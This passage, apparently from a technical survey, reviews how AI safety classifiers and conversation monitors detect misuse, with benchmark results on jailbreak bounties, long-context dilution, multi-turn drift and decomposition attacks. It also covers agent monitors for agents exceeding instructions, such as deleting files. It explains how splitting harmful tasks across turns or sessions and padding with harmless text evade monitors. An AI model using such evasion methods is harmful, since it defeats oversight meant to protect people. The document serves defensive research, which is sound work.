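Suppose the probe gives +1.5 and the blocking threshold is a score of 0.5. If the strong classifier gives −3, the combined result is 0.825 − 1.35 = −0.525, or a score of 0.37, and the exchange passes. If the strong classifier gives +2, the combined result is +1.725, or a score of 0.85, and the system blocks the answer.

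Averaging works best when the two classifiers make different mistakes. On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attacks, the probe's scores agreed less with a text classifier's scores than two text classifiers' scores agreed with each other. The probe and one text classifier together missed fewer harmful exchanges than either did alone, and fewer than the two text classifiers together. The researchers chose the weights for this comparison on the same exchanges they used to measure the result, which tends to make every combination look better than it is. Equal weights did almost as well, though.

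Anything the first stage misses never reaches the second. If the first-stage probe forwards 98% of harmful exchanges and the second stage catches 95% of those, the system catches about 93%. A stronger second classifier can't raise that above 98%.

### Thirteen vulnerabilities against two

Cunningham and colleagues tested four systems by offering outside testers maximum rewards of $25,000 to $35,000. Each tester tried to find a single method that would get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The researchers counted a method as a high-risk vulnerability if it worked on at least six of the eight questions and each of those answers was at least half as detailed as one from a model without safeguards.

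| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 100,000 attempts | Live traffic refused | Cost compared with the older system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 1.87 | 0.073% | 100% |
| Single exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.88 | 0.038% | 150% |
| First cascade | 569,000 | 5 | 0.88 | 0.036% | 28% |
| Production system, with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.51 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

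Going from separate classifiers to an exchange classifier halved the rate of vulnerabilities, but the counts are very small. The exchange classifier received 24.5% of the attempts on these two systems. If both systems were equally easy to defeat, each of the 15 vulnerabilities would have had a 24.5% chance of turning up in the exchange classifier's share, which would produce 3.7 of them on average. The probability of two or fewer is

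0.755¹⁵ + 15 × 0.245 × 0.755¹⁴ + 105 × 0.245² × 0.755¹³ ≈ 0.25.

Chance alone would therefore produce a difference at least this large in favour of the exchange classifier about one time in four. The production system's rate, which is based on a single vulnerability, is just as uncertain. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.01 to 2.8 per 100,000 attempts, which includes the older system's 1.87.

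Pooling the three newer systems gives stronger evidence. Testers found 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, and chance alone would produce a result that favourable only about 4% or 5% of the time. But that calculation treats every attempt as an independent trial. Testers submitted the production system's 198,000 attempts in an estimated 1,736 hours, or almost two a minute, so many were probably small variations on one idea, which would make the effective number of trials much smaller than the number of attempts.

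The guarded model also changed between tests, from Claude Sonnet 3.7 for the older system to Claude Opus 4 for the exchange classifier and the first cascade, and then to Claude Sonnet 4.5 for the production system. The researchers doubt that this matters much, because in earlier work the classifiers had mostly determined how robust a system was. From the first cascade onward, they also replaced four of the eight questions, gave testers sample questions with the grading criteria, and raised the top reward to $35,000. The extra help and money should make vulnerabilities easier to find, which would make the newer systems look less robust, but the new questions could have been harder or easier than the old ones.

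Consistent with the counts, testers also took longer to find a method that worked on all eight questions against the exchange classifier. They found four such methods against the older system and reported spending an average of 27 hours on each. They found only one against the exchange classifier, and it took 100 hours. Because that is a single case, the difference is suggestive at most.

No tester in the reward programme found a method that worked on all eight questions against the first cascade. According to a footnote, experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks, methods that defeat the safeguards across most questions in a field, using substantial effort and automated tools. No method is recorded as working on all eight questions against the production system either, but the same was true of the cascade until more capable attackers tried.

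The reasoning about shared answers supports exchange classifiers better than these counts do. The clearest measured gain is that the production system costs about an eighth as much to run as the first cascade. Six vulnerabilities in total are too few to show which of the two is more robust, and the production system refuses slightly more traffic. The much larger drop in refusals mentioned earlier, from 0.38% to 0.05%, is relative to the system that Sharma and colleagues described. The researchers' own version of that older design refused 0.073%.

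### When more text makes detection worse

Classifiers trained mostly on short texts can do much worse when given extra text, although an ideal classifier never would. In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) hid short test passages, some harmful and some harmless, in neutral text from Wikipedia. The combined texts ranged from about 250 to 32,000 words, with the passage at the beginning, at the end or at one of three points in between. They tested 15 classifiers, counting the strict and loose settings of Qwen3Guard separately. On average, recall on the harmful passages fell by 50 percentage points from the shortest texts to the longest.

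| Recall on harmful passages | 250 words | 1,000 | 4,000 | 16,000 | 32,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-SafeGuard, 20 billion | 83.7% | 81.6% | 81.3% | 78.6% | 68.9% |
| Qwen3Guard full-text, 8 billion, strict | 87.9% | 84.6% | 80.0% | 62.8% | 33.5% |
| Qwen3Guard streaming, 8 billion, strict | 84.6% | 79.8% | 68.7% | 27.6% | 18.4% |
| Llama Guard 3, 8 billion | 66.1% | 37.7% | 25.9% | 15.7% | 14.5% |

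Recall could have fallen because the texts were longer or because a smaller share of each text was harmful. To separate the two, Chen and colleagues filled other texts to the same lengths with copies of the harmful passage. Recall then fell by 18 points, from 85% to 68%, compared with 51 points when the filler was harmless, so most of the loss comes from the smaller share of harmful text. Recall also fell, though somewhat less, when the filler was real conversations, computer code or Chinese text.

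The researchers traced the effect inside six of the classifiers. When a language model processes a token, it gives each token it has read so far a weight, called attention, and the weights add up to 1. When the classifiers gave their verdicts, the total weight on the harmful passage was three to five times smaller in the longest texts than in the shortest. The classifiers' preference for "unsafe" over "safe" shrank along with it.

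An intervention supports this explanation. Removing everything except the harmful passage raised average recall from 48% to 70%. Keeping the same amount of random filler instead lowered it to 24%, so shortening the text didn't help by itself. Increasing attention to the harmful passage up to eightfold in the few parts of the network that respond to it most raised recall by only about 6 points. Lost attention in those parts evidently doesn't fully explain the low recall.

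Some of the missing recall may also be due to the threshold. As the texts grew longer, the streaming Qwen3Guard labeled more of them safe, whether or not they were harmful. Its false-positive rate fell from 21.5% to 4.8% while its recall collapsed, so a lower threshold for long texts might recover some of that recall. That wouldn't help GPT-OSS-SafeGuard, whose false-positive rate stayed near 20% as its recall fell.

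A streaming classifier that acts on its first flag avoids some of this dilution because it scores a harmful passage before any later text exists. Earlier text can still dilute the score, and an exchange classifier includes the user's request in every check. That request may supply the missing meaning, but if it contains a 30,000-word pasted document, it may instead make the harmful sentence harder to detect.

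#### Short pieces again

Chen and colleagues reduced the loss by cutting the text into pieces of 64 to 512 words. Their system first runs the classifier on the whole text. If the classifier labels it safe, the system may then check each piece separately and flag the text if it labels any piece harmful. The system chooses the piece size, or skips the extra checks, based on the length of the text and whether it is a request or an answer. For six classifiers, this raised the average F1 on harmful texts from 40 to 79 at the longest length. Averaged over five varied test sets, the gain was 22 points, but it was less than two points for the two classifiers that already performed best on long texts.

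These pieces are fixed windows, so they have the same problem as the hospital's, where a name can fall in one piece and a diagnosis in another. The main test doesn't measure this problem, because each text contains its harmful material in a single passage and the classifier never has to combine two distant ones.

Checking a text in pieces gives the classifier more chances to raise a false alarm, just as repeated checks on a growing answer do. A text of 32,768 words, for example, contains 128 pieces of 256 words. The F1 scores reflect false alarms, but they were measured on a test set with a far higher proportion of harmful text than live traffic.

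The two kinds of check complement each other because short windows find a harmful passage in a long text, while a reading of the whole exchange can connect distant statements, unless the surrounding text obscures them. An operator who needs both abilities has to pay to run both checks and set their thresholds based on the combined rate of false alarms.

It is less clear whether Anthropic's classifiers suffer from dilution. When Cunningham and colleagues compared probes with text classifiers on recorded attacks, they limited the exchanges to 20,000 tokens (roughly 15,000 words), less than half the length at which the open classifiers did worst.

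### What deployed classifiers receive

OpenAI also runs a two-stage check on conversations with GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a first stage of fast classifiers, some of which use the model's activations, that detect messages about biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. Those messages go to a second model, which is trained to reason about safety and can block the answer. OpenAI's first stage sorts by topic, whereas Anthropic's looks for attempts to obtain harmful content. A topic filter passes on more harmless questions from students and researchers, and it leaves the second stage to judge intent.

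In some higher-risk uses, OpenAI combines this with a release policy. The user sees text immediately until the activation classifiers indicate that harmful content may be coming. The system then pauses the display while a separate check determines whether to resume or block the answer, so only users whose answers look suspicious have to wait.

Another monitor looks for an agent that exceeds its instructions, for example by deleting files the user wanted to keep. It reads the model's reasoning and actions as well as the conversation, but depending on how a developer accesses the model, some requests arrive without an identifier that links them to earlier ones. OpenAI still monitors these requests, but the system cannot join them into a complete record of what the agent did or automatically pause the conversation. In one older programming interface, this monitor doesn't run. Where the monitor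 does run, it works while the agent is acting, so a harmful action can happen before it intervenes.

The amount of context a check sees also differs between users. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company has widened the context of its monitoring for accounts it considers high-risk, to catch cyber misuse it would otherwise miss. The wider check applies to accounts that have already attracted attention, so it would not cover someone whose messages have all looked harmless so far.

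Anthropic's recent safeguards cover broader topics than the weapons classifiers in the 2026 tests. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes safeguards that keep the model from performing certain tasks in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. When Anthropic launched the earlier Claude Fable 5 in June, it said in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average and sometimes caught harmless requests.

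This figure isn't directly comparable with the production system's 0.05%, which counts exchanges. If each session contained ten exchanges and the safeguards triggered independently on 0.5% of them, they would trigger in about 4.9% of sessions. That 0.5% would still be ten times the production system's rate. Anthropic said it had tuned the safeguards conservatively to release the model quickly. A trigger also has milder consequences than a refusal, because Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, answers the request instead.

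## Can monitors catch harm spread over many turns?

A classifier that reads each request together with its answer can still miss harm that builds up over a conversation. Suppose a family's chatbot must not tell ten-year-old Anna what she is getting for her birthday. Anna can learn the secret in two ways.

She can shift the conversation gradually, asking first about birthday traditions, then about what children her age usually get, then about what her parents tend to buy, and finally about what they have bought this year. The friendly exchange before the last question may make the chatbot more willing to answer it. But that question openly breaks the rule, so a classifier could catch it without reading the earlier turns.

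Anna can also split her question into harmless parts, which is called decomposition. Suppose there are eight possible presents. Instead of asking which one is hers, she asks whether it has wheels, whether it is for outdoor use and whether it needs batteries. Each answer alone fits four of the presents, but the three together fit only one.

Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, define decomposition along these lines. If h is a harmful goal and q₁, …, q_k are the user's requests, the requests are a decomposition of h when

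q₁, …, q_k together accomplish h, but no single qᵢ accomplishes h.

In the example, h is finding out what the present is and k is 3. A monitor that reads one message at a time may estimate a near-zero probability of harm for each, even though the probability given the whole conversation approaches 1. Anna might ask the three questions only to learn whether to clear a space in the garage, and they would still reveal the present, so a monitor cannot be certain of her purpose from the questions alone.

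### Tracking drift

The usual defence scores each turn separately and stops the conversation when a score crosses a threshold. *DeepContext* (2026) points out that this assumes the current turn, perhaps with the previous reply, contains everything the classifier needs. It instead uses a memory that the system updates at each turn as risk accumulates. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) proposes tracking how far the topic has moved, how much the model has disclosed and whether its refusals are softening. *THRD* (2026) describes a system that reviews the history for signs of a harmful purpose and carries its assessment of each answer into the next turn. A partly helpful answer can show where the conversation is heading even if it breaks no rule.

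*Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (Hu, Salih and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that modeling the whole conversation helps. Its detector turns each message into a numerical summary. A second network then compares the summaries and can also draw on individual words for detail. The researchers tested the detector on 14,038 conversations, including 5,856 attacks.

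| Detector | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, last four turns | 36.2% | 3.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, whole conversation, majority of three analyses | 37.0% | 3.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 78.3% | 5.8% |
| Trained detector that averages the summaries | 75.6% | 4.6% |
| Trained detector that compares the summaries | 92.1% | 2.8% |

Llama did hardly any better with the whole conversation than with the last four turns, so access to the history was not enough. The two trained detectors start from the same kind of summary, but the one that compares the summaries had 16.5 points higher recall than the one that averages them. Averaging gives every turn equal weight, so a few revealing turns can have little effect on the result when most turns are ordinary.

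The lead over Claude is harder to interpret. Hu and colleagues trained the detector on 98,626 conversations, including the same broad kinds of attack as the test, while Claude and Llama had no such training. They removed test conversations that overlapped with the training set, but the two sets still shared some sources. They also work for Zscaler, a company that sells security services. They scored each conversation only once, at the last user message, so the results don't show whether the detector would have flagged the attack in time.

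#### A guarantee about timing

*Conf-Guard* (Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem, 2026) addresses timing. Its system computes a score at every turn and ends the conversation when the score crosses a threshold. The paper contributes a method for choosing that threshold with a statistical guarantee.

Suppose an operator wants to stop at least 90% of attacks before a harmful answer reaches the user, and has 60 recorded attacks in which someone has marked the first harmful answer. The system picks the least strict threshold that would have stopped at least 55 of them in time (0.9 × 61 = 54.9, rounded up). It then has at least a 90% chance of stopping a new attack in time, whatever the score is based on.

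The guarantee requires new attacks to come from the same source as the recorded ones, which is doubtful when attackers change their methods. When the researchers set the threshold on some attack strategies and tested it on others, the promised rate held in most but not all cases. The guarantee also does not limit false alarms, so a system that ended every conversation immediately would satisfy it. With a poor score, the system therefore interrupts many users instead of missing many attacks.

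Zhang and colleagues compared their system with ordinary classifiers. They set every threshold to stop 5% of harmless conversations, then measured the share of attacks that still produced a harmful answer.

| Source of the attacks | Llama Guard 3, latest turn only | Llama Guard 3, with history | Best single-turn classifier | Conf-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 40.7% | 37.2% | 31.4% | 19.8% |
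| Gemini | 22.6% | 60.6% | 9.6% | 10.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 22.1% | 42.8% | 5.8% | 3.8% |

Giving Llama Guard 3 the history made it much worse on the attacks written by models and only slightly better on those written by people. This fits the earlier finding that harmless surrounding text can hide a harmful passage from a classifier.

Little of Conf-Guard's advantage comes from using earlier turns. Its best versions combine an existing classifier's score with a measure of how unusual the latest turn is compared with a collection of harmless turns. Most of these classifiers process only the latest turn. A good single-turn classifier with a well-chosen threshold can evidently work well against drift that ends in an openly harmful answer.

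#### Reasoning before each answer

In another approach, the model that answers the user also assesses where the conversation is heading. *TRACE* (Miah, Anika and colleagues, 2026) trains Llama 3.1 8B to do this. Before each answer, the model lists signs of manipulation, rates an innocent and a hostile reading of the user's intent, and gives the conversation a risk score from 1 to 5. The score determines whether the model answers fully, answers cautiously or refuses.

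The researchers tested it with seven automated attack methods, each pursuing 120 harmful goals. On average, the attacks succeeded 14.5% of the time, compared with 74.9% against the same model without a defence and 55.1% against the model protected by a version of Llama Guard 3 adapted to long conversations. During attacks, the model detected signs of manipulation at 4% of first turns and 85% of seventh turns, but it almost never detected them in harmless conversations.

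The strongest competitor was STAIR, a model trained to reason about the safety of single requests. Attacks succeeded against it 31.4% of the time on average. TRACE's training data came from five of the seven attack methods. On those five, attacks succeeded about 13% of the time against TRACE and 35% against STAIR. On the two methods new to TRACE, the averages were 19.6% and 22.1%, so most of its lead comes from familiar attacks. TRACE fully answered 93.3% of harmless requests about sensitive subjects, compared with 53.1% for STAIR. Those requests were single prompts, however, so they don't test whether TRACE would wrongly refuse late in a long harmless conversation.

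Miah and colleagues counted an average of 251 reasoning tokens per turn in harmless conversations. At 50 tokens a second, this reasoning would delay the first word of each answer by about five seconds.

### Requests that pass one at a time

Single-turn classifiers have much less evidence to judge when a harmful task is split across turns, because no turn needs to be openly harmful. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav (2026) introduce DecompBench, a set of 253 harmful tasks for agents that work with databases, file storage and messaging systems. They first drew each task as a graph of dependent steps, so that no single step would complete it. A language model then divided each task into three to nine requests, averaging six.

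Three guard models, which are language models trained to classify text as safe or unsafe, classified each request by itself. Llama Guard 4 labelled 97.3% of the requests harmless, Qwen3Guard 96.5% and Granite Guardian 97.0%. Each task had six requests, so even if every flag fell on a different task, a system that stopped at the first flag would interrupt at most 16% to 21% of the tasks, depending on the model. A person who checked 150 of the requests agreed with about 95% to 99% of the models' "harmless" labels, so the labels were mostly right about the individual requests.

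The researchers then gave each task, both whole and in parts, to seven agents. They counted a task as completed only if the final state of the databases and files passed every check, and as refused if the agent declined any part of it.

| | Whole task | Divided task |
|---|---|---|
| Refused, six of the agents | 88.3–96.4% | 5.5–16.6% |
| Refused, Qwen3-Coder-30B | 23.8% | 1.8% |
| Completed, six of the agents | at most 2.8% | 42.7–68.3% |
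| Completed, Qwen3-Coder-30B | 15.7% | 32.0% |

The six agents included GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, so strong safety training on whole requests didn't carry over to the parts. When an agent failed to complete a divided task, it had usually made a mistake in using the software. Refusals accounted for only 2.8% to 32.1% of these failures. A small model with its safety training removed refused nothing but completed none of the whole tasks. An attacker therefore has a reason to divide the task and give the parts to a capable, safety-trained agent.

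Kothamasu and colleagues cleared the conversation between requests, so an agent could recognise the overall goal only from what earlier steps had left in the databases and files. They tested no monitors or other defences. Their results show that little protection remains when the agent can't remember earlier requests, but they don't measure how much a memory of those requests would help.

Reading every turn would probably help guard models catch only some of the harm spread across them. *AgentHazard* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) collected 2,653 harmful tasks made up of steps that each look legitimate, and showed guard models the first step, then the first two, and so on until they had seen them all. Llama Guard 3 flagged 4.1% of the tasks after the first step and 27.0% after the last. The three sizes of Qwen3Guard flagged between 0.9% and 2.3% after the first step and between 15.3% and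 16.6% after the last. The largest has over ten times as many parameters as the smallest but did no better, which Feng and colleagues take as a sign that the training examples are the problem. These guards learned mainly to recognise harmful messages, and joining the steps doesn't necessarily produce a text that resembles one.

### Rereading the conversation at every step

A sequential monitor typically uses a general language model instead of a specialised classifier. After each new message, it rereads the conversation so far and estimates how likely it is that the requests together serve a harmful purpose. Yueh-Han Chen and colleagues proposed using such monitors against decomposition attacks in *Monitoring Decomposition Attacks in LLMs with Lightweight Sequential Monitors* (2025). According to Pramod and colleagues, the dataset from that paper, DecomposedHarm, contains harmful tasks that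 a model divided and people then checked. The part about agents has 582 harmful and 583 harmless sequences. The harmful ones contain three to thirteen requests, with a median of seven.

Yueh-Han Chen and colleagues scored their monitors on the user's requests and counted a flag as a success if it came no later than the request that made the harmful goal achievable. They reported that sequential monitors perform well even with cheap models, and that mixing in unrelated harmless requests makes the harm harder to recognise.

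Pramod and colleagues turned the same sequences into full conversations with an agent that replies and uses tools. They tested nine versions of the original monitor prompts along with monitors of their own. They compared the monitors partly by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful conversation scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting as half. For this measure, a conversation's score is the highest score it received at any point. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means every harmful conversation scores above every harmless one.

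Google's Gemma 4, used as the monitor, had an AUC of 0.90 when it read only the agent's latest message and 0.96 when it reread the whole conversation. With at most 10% of harmless conversations flagged, recall rose from 78.4% to 95.6%. The original prompts had AUCs between 0.84 and 0.96. For the four versions with worked examples, no threshold could meet the 10% limit, because more than 10% of harmless conversations received the highest possible score.

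Many of these conversations contain steps that are harmful in themselves, which helps explain why the single-message monitor's recall, at 78.4%, is higher than the DecompBench results might suggest. In 60% of the conversations where a labelling model found a harmful action, the agent committed to something harmful before it committed to the final goal. Such conversations still fit the definition of decomposition, which only requires that no single request accomplish the whole goal, but they contain many clues that a more careful decomposition might not.

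#### Unrelated requests and cost

Pramod and colleagues tested the effect of unrelated requests by inserting a harmless request into each gap between requests in the harmful sequences, with a probability of one half. With Gemma, this lowered the monitors' recall by one to five points and changed AUC by at most 0.012. The problem Yueh-Han Chen and colleagues had described therefore remained, but it was small. An attacker could insert many more harmless requests, so the result may not hold for much longer conversations.

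Rereading adds as much computation here as it does within a single answer. The harmful conversations without insertions averaged about 30 messages. In a conversation of that length with equally long messages, a sequential monitor that runs after every message processes 15.5 times as many tokens as one that reads each message once. The sequential monitor also writes a short explanation before each score, and the researchers averaged five samples for every decision.

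Small models can do much of this monitoring. On the conversations without insertions, the 2-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5 had an AUC of 0.94 and a recall of 88.3% as a sequential monitor, compared with 0.96 and 96.9% for the 27-billion-parameter version. An operator could also reduce the number of checks by running the monitor only after the agent's messages.

### The harm window

The 95.6% recall counts a flag raised anywhere in a harmful conversation, even on the first message or after the damage is done. Pramod and colleagues therefore defined a harm window, which opens when the agent first commits to anything harmful and closes when it takes the action that accomplishes the overall goal.

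In one of their examples, a user leads an agent to steal a fictional company's financial data. The agent drafts a deceptive email at message 14 and commits to sending it at message 25. It commits to passing the stolen data to the attacker at message 67 and does so at message 68. The window runs from message 25 to message 68. It doesn't start at message 14 because an unsent draft harms nobody.

A monitor gets credit for a conversation only if its first flag falls inside the window. If the first flag comes at message 14, a second flag at message 25 doesn't count, because the system would already have stopped the agent. The median window for decomposition is ten messages long.

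The monitors look very different when judged this way. The table shows results with Gemma 4. Recall and the share of first flags inside the window each use the threshold that gave the best result for that measure while flagging at most 10% of harmless conversations.

| Monitor | What it judges | AUC | Recall | First flag in the window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single message | The agent's latest action, read alone | 0.904 | 78.4% | 33.4% |
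| Sequential | The purpose of the whole conversation so far | 0.960 | 95.6% | 16.6% |
| Sequential, action only | The agent's latest action, in the light of the conversation | 0.952 | 94.3% | 43.3% |
| Extract and evaluate | Suspicious quotations from the conversation | 0.953 | 93.2% | 49.5% |
| Simplest prompt of Yueh-Han Chen and colleagues | The requests and tool results so far | 0.945 | 94.4% | 13.6% |

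The monitor with the highest AUC and recall has one of the worst results for timing. The monitor with the best timing uses two model calls. The first picks out suspicious quotations, and the second scores them using only those quotations and the user's first message. With Gemma, even this monitor placed its first flag inside the window in fewer than half of the harmful conversations. With Qwen3.6, a different monitor did best, at 53.8%.

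The monitors lose credit almost entirely for flagging too early. The sequential monitor loses some of this credit because of how the researchers define the window. It often flags the user's request just before the agent agrees to it, but the window opens only with the agent's reply. After an adjustment for this, it did about as well as the monitor that judges only actions. Opening the window four messages earlier raised the five tested monitors' scores by 14 to 27 points without changing their ranking.

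Larger models didn't solve the timing problem. Among versions of Qwen3.5 from 2 to 27 billion parameters, the action monitor's share of well-timed flags rose only from 47% to 52%, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna reached 49%. These models are better at recognising harmful conversations, but they are instructed to judge how suspicious an action is, not whether the agent has now committed to harm. A more explicit instruction might improve the timing, though the experiments don't test this.

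#### Conversations that end in a refusal

The researchers also built 1,644 conversations in which the agent refuses. Each copies the opening of a harmful conversation and ends with a refusal where the window would have opened, where the agent would have committed to the final goal, or somewhere in between.

An agent that refuses at the start of the window never does anything harmful. With most of the models tested, the monitors that judge the agent's actions still flagged between 28% and 48% of these conversations, well over the 10% limit. With all but one of the models, the sequential monitor gave the refusal itself an average score between 8.0 and 9.3 out of 10, apparently because the refusal mentions the harmful plan.

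Pramod and colleagues found a similar confusion in prompt injection, where the harmful instruction is hidden in something the agent reads, such as an email. All of their conversations on this threat contain such an instruction, but the agent ignores it in the harmless ones. The sequential monitor had an AUC of 0.52, barely better than chance. The version that judges the agent's actions reached 0.985 and placed 94.9% of its first flags inside the window. Judging the agent's actions is the better choice when the harmful text comes from someone other than the user.

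#### How reliable are the measurements?

Gemma wrote all the agents' replies to the divided tasks and invented the results of their tool calls. It could see the harmful goal as it wrote, and sometimes acted on it too soon. To check whether this gave the monitor extra clues, the researchers regenerated 50 conversations without showing Gemma the goal. The sequential monitor flagged 40 of them, compared with 42 of the originals, and the median position of the first flag was the same. The main monitors also ranked similarly with other monitor models, so the results don't depend on Gemma judging its own writing. But no real attacker wrote any of these conversations, and attackers who adapt to a monitor may leave fewer signs.

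The labels are also uncertain. Claude Opus 5 chose the message that opens each window, and GPT-5.6 Sol independently labelled 40 of the same conversations. The two chose the same message in 27 of the 40 (67.5%). Most of their disagreements were about whether an action was harmful at all.

A disagreement about where the window opens affects the score only if the monitor's first flag falls between the two proposed openings. This may happen often, because the action monitors' successful flags tend to come right at the start of the window. If another labeller moved the opening one message later, some of these flags would count as early. The timing results exclude 105 of the 1,164 harmful conversations, because the labelling model found no concretely harmful action in them.

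The best figures are probably somewhat optimistic too, because the researchers chose each threshold on the same conversations they used to measure the result. When they chose it on separate harmless conversations, the share of well-timed flags on decomposed tasks fell by about 12 percentage points on average with Gemma.

The limit of 10% false positives is also very lenient. Pramod and colleagues tested three main monitors with Gemma on decomposition and prompt injection. At a limit of 2%, five of the six combinations of monitor and attack had no usable threshold. Anthropic's production classifiers flag 0.05% of exchanges. The tested monitors could therefore select conversations for closer examination, but they would interrupt far too many people if they stopped conversations by themselves.

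### Is an early flag a mistake?

Yueh-Han Chen and colleagues count an early flag on a harmful conversation as a success and Pramod and colleagues do not, though both choices are defensible.

An early flag prevents the harm. Every conversation in the timing results turned harmful, so stopping it sooner affected no innocent users, and the limit on false positives already accounts for the harmless conversations. Pramod and colleagues inspected 21 early flags and found that they often fell on preparatory steps, such as drafting a deceptive email. Only one came when the conversation contained nothing harmful. A security team would probably want to know about the draft before the agent sent it.

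Waiting is especially risky when the harm comes from information. After two of Anna's three questions, only two presents are still possible. A monitor that blocks the third answer technically enforces the rule, but Anna already has an even chance of guessing right. Similarly, someone who has collected all but one part of a dangerous procedure may be able to find the last part elsewhere.

Stopping conversations at an early flag can interrupt people who have done nothing wrong, because a harmless conversation can open the same way as an attack. The benchmark's false-positive rate may not reflect how often this would happen in practice, because it depends on how many of the harmless test conversations begin like an attack. A company's real users include security trainers who draft deceptive emails and novelists who ask about crimes.

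The conversations that end in a refusal give some idea of this problem, since they begin exactly like attacks. Their high flag rates suggest that the monitors respond strongly to the opening, whatever the agent does next. But these conversations are an imperfect substitute for innocent ones, because their users were still pursuing a harmful goal, and an operator might reasonably want to know about such users even though the agent refused.

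Waiting to intervene can be fairly safe with agents, because the system can let the agent prepare and then block the first harmful action, such as sending an email. This requires a monitor that reliably recognises the harmful action and software that holds the action until the monitor has checked it.

How much an early flag hurts an innocent user also depends on what it triggers. Having a stronger model check the agent's next actions, or having the agent ask what the email is for, takes the user a few seconds, but ending the conversation or suspending the account can do real damage. The harm window doesn't distinguish between these responses, and it treats a flag one message early the same as one twenty messages early. An operator choosing a monitor would therefore need to know how early its flags come as well as how many fall inside the window.

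## What if the pieces never meet in one conversation?

A sequential monitor can connect Anna's three questions about her present only if she asks them in the same conversation. If she opens a new chat for each question and collects the answers in a notebook, each chat contains one harmless question, and no monitor reads the notebook.

Who could still connect the questions depends on where she asks them.

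| Where Anna asks | Who could connect the questions |
|---|---|
| New chats on one account | The provider, if it keeps the chats and compares them |
| Several accounts with one provider | The provider, if it can tell that the accounts belong together |
| Several providers | Nobody, unless the providers share records |
| A model on her own computer | Nobody |

In *Magnet*, Isak and Dressman (2026) measured how much separate sessions help someone with a harmful goal. They took two harmful tasks, one of which was creating a phishing kit (a fake login page and the email that lures people to it), and divided each into steps. They then gave the steps to nine models in three ways, with 360 runs for each. A run succeeded if the combined results contained at least half of the components on a checklist. The success rate was 18.7% when one prompt contained all the steps, 26% when the steps came one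 after another in a single conversation, and 37.4% when each step went to a new session. For two of the models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4, dividing the task made little difference.

### Permitted pieces, forbidden whole

In their 2023 paper, Glukhov and colleagues gave a general argument that doesn't depend on undecidability. Write a forbidden text w as

w = S(e₁, …, eₙ),

where e₁, …, eₙ are the pieces and S is the structure, meaning the way they fit together. A filter that receives one piece at a time can check only whether that piece is permitted, because it has neither S nor the other pieces. Any text can be divided like this, if necessary into single letters, and a model that couldn't write letters would be useless. No filter that judges each output separately can therefore guarantee that a user won't end up with w.

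Anyone who can arrange the letters into w must already know w, so the model has contributed nothing. Dividing a task therefore helps only if the pieces contain something the user lacked and the user knows how to combine them. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge this limit and say the practical risk must be judged case by case. They recommend treating the problem as one of computer security, with access controls and monitoring of users.

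### How much do the answers reveal together?

*Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2024) proposes measuring what a user learns instead of judging whether each answer is permitted. It distinguishes a security adversary, who succeeds by making the model produce a forbidden output, from an inferential adversary, who succeeds by becoming more confident of a forbidden conclusion, even if the outputs look innocent.

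Let p₀ be the adversary's confidence in the forbidden conclusion before asking anything, and p₁ the confidence afterwards. The "impermissible information leakage" is

p₁ × log(p₁ ÷ p₀).

The logarithm measures the proportional rise in confidence, and the factor p₁ gives less weight to a rise that leaves the adversary unsure. Rises from 0.1 to 0.9 and from 0.001 to 0.009 are both ninefold, but the first counts a hundred times as much.

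Suppose Anna's present is a bicycle. With logarithms to base 2, which give the result in bits, her three answers leak the following amounts.

| Answers so far | Confidence that it is a bicycle | Total leakage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/8 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/4 | 0.25 bits |
| 2 | 1/2 | 1 bit |
| 3 | 1 | 3 bits |

Any one of these answers alone would leak 0.25 bits, but together they leak 3.

To obtain a guarantee, Glukhov and colleagues average the leakage over the answers the model might give. Suppose a safeguard keeps this expected leakage at or below ε for every single question. They prove that the expected leakage from k questions asked in separate conversations is at most

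kε + D,

where D measures how strongly the answers depend on one another beyond what the secret itself explains.

D is zero in Anna's case, because the present determines every answer. If all eight presents are equally likely, each answer has a one-in-two chance of fitting the bicycle, so one question has an expected leakage of 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125 bits. All three answers fit it with probability 1/8, so the three questions together have an expected leakage of 1/8 × 3 = 0.375 bits, exactly three times as much.

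D matters when one answer is needed to interpret another. Suppose one chat gives Anna a numbered list of the eight presents in random order, and another tells her that hers is number 5. Neither answer alone reveals anything about which present is hers, so both could pass with ε = 0, but together they identify it.

The safeguard that Glukhov and colleagues propose returns the model's answer with probability t and a blank otherwise. They set t to ε divided by the largest expected leakage of any single answer, capped at 1. If the most revealing answer would leak 0.5 bits and ε is 0.05, then t is 0.1, so nine out of ten replies are blank and the model is only 10% as useful on the questions where the safeguard operates. Keeping the total leakage for 100 questions at 0.05 bits, with D = 0, requires a limit of 0.0005 bits per question, so only one reply in 1,000 gets through.

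Another of their theorems concerns what honest users can learn under any safeguard that meets the limit. They can still learn a lot if their subject has little to do with the forbidden conclusion, or if the answers make an adversary more confident of a harmless conclusion. But a student whose question overlaps heavily with a dangerous one is restricted almost as tightly as an attacker.

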